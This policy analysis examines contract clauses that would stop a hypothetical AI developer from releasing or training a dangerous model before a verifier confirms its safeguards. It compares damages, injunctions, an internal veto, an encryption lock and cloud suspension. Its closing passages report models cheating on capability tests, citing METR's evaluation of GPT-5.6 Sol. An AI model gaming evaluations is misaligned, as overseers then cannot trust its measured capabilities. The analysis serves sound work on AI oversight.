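Larch, a hypothetical AI developer, has pledged not to release any model that scores above 50 percent on a named hacking test until an outside verifier confirms in writing that the model's safeguards work. It made the pledge to an association of hospitals and software companies, whose members agreed in return to buy its services. On day 0, its newest model scores 58 percent. Larch's managers still want to offer the model to customers through rented servers on day 20, as planned.

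| Assumed fact | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Day on which the verifier will confirm the safeguards | Day 80 |
| Extra profit from early release | $1 billion a month, or about $33 million a day |
| Gain from releasing on day 20 instead of day 80 | $2 billion |
| Agreed damages | $3 billion |
| Chance that someone notices a public release | 100 percent |
| Chance that the association then wins and collects | 60 percent |
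| Cost of the servers that Larch rents for the model | $15 million a day |

The assumed profit is modest for a leading developer. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue at $50 billion a year, or about $4.2 billion a month. A new model adds only part of that, because older models already bring in some of it.

Day 80 allows for a four-week review, repairs and another four-week review. Outside testers usually get less time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with AI help from developers' and testers' reports, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and METR had three weeks with GPT-5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations.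 A verifier that followed the code and started on day 0 would miss a day-20 deadline even if it found nothing wrong.

OpenAI followed a similar timeline with GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level and judged its own safeguards sufficient. The release began on 3 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), 20 business days after the first finding. Outside bodies tested the model, but OpenAI decided when it was ready, a decision that Larch's pledge gives to the verifier.

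Astra went to a limited set of organisations before it went to the public. A developer could argue that such a preview isn't a release, so in all five versions below, "release" means giving the model or its weights to anyone outside Larch except the verifier. A "covered model" is one that scores above 50 percent on the test.

### Five versions of the clause

The simplest version is a promise with agreed damages:

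> Larch will not release a covered model before the verifier confirms its safeguards in writing. If Larch breaks this promise, it will pay the association $3 billion within 30 days. Both parties accept this sum as a reasonable estimate of the members' losses.

Larch releases the model on day 20, and nobody can stop it. The payment falls due on day 50. If Larch refuses to pay, the association has to sue, and customers keep using the model in the meantime.

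In the next version, Larch consents to an injunction:

> Larch will not release a covered model before the verifier confirms its safeguards in writing, and will send the association every covered test result on the day it arrives. Larch consents to a temporary restraining order and an injunction against any earlier release, without security. It accepts that money would be an inadequate remedy, because the harm could exceed everything Larch owns.

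The association learns of the result on day 0, asks Larch to postpone the release, and goes to court on day 10 when Larch refuses. If the judge accepts Larch's consent, a restraining order could be in place by day 13. In California the order would normally last until a hearing no later than day 35, so the association would need a preliminary injunction to delay the release until day 80.

If the judge refuses the restraining order, a preliminary injunction would probably come too late for the association. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Department of Defense on 26 March 2026. Anthropic had sued only 17 days earlier, but even at that speed the association would get its ruling on day 27, a week after the release. At the pace of Musk's motion against OpenAI, the ruling would come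 on day 105, after the verifier had finished.

An internal veto belongs in Larch's charter:

> No officer may release a covered model until the safety committee has received the verifier's confirmation and voted to approve the release. A vacant seat counts as a vote against. The board may not remove a committee member while a covered model awaits approval.

This restriction applies from day 0, and the committee only has to withhold approval. There is now some evidence that such committees delay releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring agreements, quotes trial testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that the company had not pushed back. The public still doesn't know which models these were or how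 long the delays lasted.

The campaign also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. As of September, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Larch's clause protects committee members from dismissal during a dispute, but not from the influence of colleagues whose product they are delaying. If Larch's managers ignore the committee, the release still happens, although they may lose their jobs and a stockholder can sue.

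A technical lock removes the need for managers to obey:

> Larch will keep every copy of a covered model encrypted, so that a server can load it only with signatures from both Larch and the key holder. The key holder will wait for the verifier's confirmation before signing for any server that customers can reach.

On day 20 the servers can't load the model, so the release fails even if no one notices the attempt. But Larch's researchers will already have unlocked the model on other machines for testing. If an engineer can connect one of those machines to customers, Larch can release the model from there, so the key holder should approve only test machines with no such connection.

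Larch also can't buy the complete lock yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of saved copies among Astra's protections. Encryption protects a model from thieves, but it restrains the developer only if someone else holds one of the keys.

The last version makes Larch forfeit its cloud service:

> If Larch releases a covered model without the verifier's confirmation, the provider will, within four hours of receiving the verifier's certificate of breach, suspend every server that runs the model. The suspension will last until the verifier confirms the safeguards. Larch will keep paying for the suspended servers.

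Suppose the verifier signs the certificate on day 21. The service stops that same day. By then customers have had the model for about a day, which may be long enough for a criminal to get what they need. Larch earns $33 million from the early release, but then pays $15 million a day for idle servers until day 80, or $885 million in total.

The result changes if Larch can rent servers elsewhere. If it resumes service on day 31, the model is on sale for 50 of the 60 days and earns about $1.67 billion. After paying for the idle servers, Larch is still about $780 million ahead. The clause therefore has to be in every computing contract Larch signs, and there could be many. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing.

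| Form | Who must act | Day the stop takes effect | Cost to Larch of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed damages | The association, by suing | Never | $1.8 billion expected |
| Consent to an injunction | The association and a judge | Day 13 with a restraining order; otherwise day 27 or later | Legal fees; contempt if it defies an order |
| Internal veto | The committee, by withholding approval | Day 0, if managers obey | Managers' jobs; a possible stockholder lawsuit |
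| Technical lock | Nobody | Day 0 | Nothing beyond the wasted effort |
| Forfeiture of cloud service | The verifier and the provider | Day 21 | $885 million |

### Does the damages version deter Larch?

If Larch breaks its promise, it expects to gain $2 billion and pay 60 percent of $3 billion, or $1.8 billion, which leaves it $200 million ahead. The margin is small enough that changing one assumption can reverse the result.

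| Changed assumption | Expected cost | Gain | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| Chance of recovery rises to 80 percent | $2.4 billion | $2 billion | No |
| Early release is worth $4.2 billion a month | $1.8 billion | $8.4 billion | Yes |
| Verifier finishes on day 50 | $1.8 billion | $1 billion | No |

The breach is no longer profitable once the chance of recovery passes 67 percent or the verifier can finish before day 74. The drafter should probably work on the verifier's speed first, because Larch has good reason to agree to a faster review but not to a larger penalty. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, with the supervisor keeping both records. These records would show whether a review in under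 74 days is realistic.

Slow payment makes the higher chance of recovery less useful. If the association collects only after three years, and Larch discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the expected cost at an 80 percent chance of recovery falls from $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion, which makes the breach profitable again.

The gain can also outgrow a fixed sum. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If Larch's gain grew as fast, $3 billion agreed in January would be far too little by August. The parties could make the sum rise with the model's number of users, which roughly tracks both Larch's profit and the harm the association's members might suffer. A sum tied directly to Larch's profit would look more like a penalty.

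### A training run and a weights release

Suppose instead that the test result arrives when Larch has 60 days of training left, and that the pledge forbids further training until the verifier confirms that the model is securely contained. Under the damages version, Larch finishes the run on day 60 and may have to pay damages. The court has more time to act than it had with the release. A restraining order on day 13 would interrupt the run with 47 days to go, and even a preliminary injunction on day 27 would interrupt it with 33 days to go.

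A run already under way continues until someone stops it. Under the internal veto, the committee could order a halt on day 1 if it hears about the result, but it is safer to change the veto so that the run needs the committee's approval again every week. A lock with weekly licences would stop the run by day 7 if the key holder refuses the next licence. A cloud provider could stop the run on day 1, within four hours of receiving a certificate, if Larch is training on the provider's machines.

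OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can pause and resume training. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also estimates that the company's new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of the work it monitors. But OpenAI chose the conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them. A two-week pause that delayed the release by two weeks would cost Larch about $467 million, so Larch would have good reason to decide quickly.

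If Larch plans to publish the model's weights on day 20, a restraining order on day 13 would come in time, but an injunction on day 27 would be too late. Suspending Larch's servers on day 21 would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The committee can still refuse beforehand, and the lock can block the export. Agreed damages would cost Larch the same as before, although the harm could continue for years.

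| Form | Training run under way | Internal use | Hosted release | Weights release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed damages | Only imposes a cost | Only imposes a cost | Only imposes a cost | Only imposes a cost |
| Consent to an injunction | May stop it | May stop it | May stop it | May stop it |
| Internal veto | May stop it | May stop it | May stop it | May stop it |
| Technical lock | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
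| Forfeiture of cloud service | May stop it | Only imposes a cost | May stop it | Only imposes a cost |

The entries for the lock assume that it works and covers every chip and every copy of the model. Forfeiture of cloud service does little about internal use, which needs only a few machines. An injunction against internal use is possible but unlikely, since the association would first have to find out about the use. A veto is more practical. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone uses them internally, and Larch could give its committee control of a similar check.

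### Combining a lock with a penalty

The lock is the only form that stops all four acts, so Larch's managers would have more reason to get rid of it than to attack it directly. They could appoint a more obliging key holder, or move the model to a sister company that never signed the pledge. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a laboratory facing a costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to do business with a laboratory only if it accepts supervision.

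A combined clause can use the lock to block the release and a forfeiture to penalise attempts to remove the lock:

> Larch will keep every copy of a covered model under the lock, and the key holder will open the lock for release only with the verifier's written confirmation. Larch breaks this agreement if it makes a copy outside the lock, replaces the verifier or key holder without the association's consent, or transfers the model to anyone who has not signed. When the verifier certifies such a breach, the bank will pay the association $800 million, and every cloud provider will suspend work on the model until the lock is back in place.

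The bank pays under a letter of credit, so the association doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. The penalty can be much smaller than in the damages version because an attempt to remove the lock may fail. Let *a* be the chance that it succeeds. Larch will leave the lock alone if

*a* × *G* < *q* × *r* × *F*

where *G*, *q*, *r* and *F* are the gain, the chance of detection, the chance of payment and the sum, as before. Assume that *a* is 25 percent, *q* is 70 percent and *r* is 95 percent. The attempt is worth $500 million to Larch, so any sum above about $750 million deters it, even without the suspension. Damages alone would have to exceed $3.3 billion.

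Until the complete lock exists, the drafter would have to use a veto instead, preferably one attached to a special share. Managers can defy a veto more easily than a lock, and if their chance of success rises to 60 percent, the sum has to exceed $1.8 billion. If an attempt fails and the association loses nothing, Larch could also sue to recover the $800 million on the ground that it was a penalty.

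Larch will sometimes have a good reason to change the lock, for example if the key holder goes bankrupt. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI has two useful rules for such changes. The notice period for a major change doesn't start until OpenAI has supplied all the required information, and OpenAI's nonprofit pays for the experts the attorney general hires to review it. The 21-day notice period would be too short for Larch because it would end long before the verifier had finished, so the association should ask for 120 days.

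Everyone should also practise enforcing the pledge. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Before Larch finishes its next model, the key holder could refuse to sign for an older one while the verifier watches Larch try to load it. The cloud providers could rehearse a suspension on a small test run.

The whole design fails if the verifier confirms safeguards that don't work. The key holder then opens the lock, the cloud providers serve the model, and the bank pays nothing, because Larch has kept its pledge. This could happen without Larch lying. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an argument by the researcher Jonas Schuett that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially. With $2 billion at stake, Larch has reason to build safeguards that pass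 the verifier's tests, whether or not they would stop a determined attacker.

A model can also make tests unreliable by cheating on them. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task, in hours of human work, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR still concluded, partly from test scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model was not at OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

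Larch's contract should therefore treat an inconclusive test as a refusal and let the verifier publish its findings without Larch's permission. It could also require a second verifier to confirm the safeguards. If each verifier approved bad safeguards 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve them only 1 percent of the time. But two verifiers that use similar tests tend to make the same mistakes, and a model that has learned to cheat on one set of tests may well cheat on the other.
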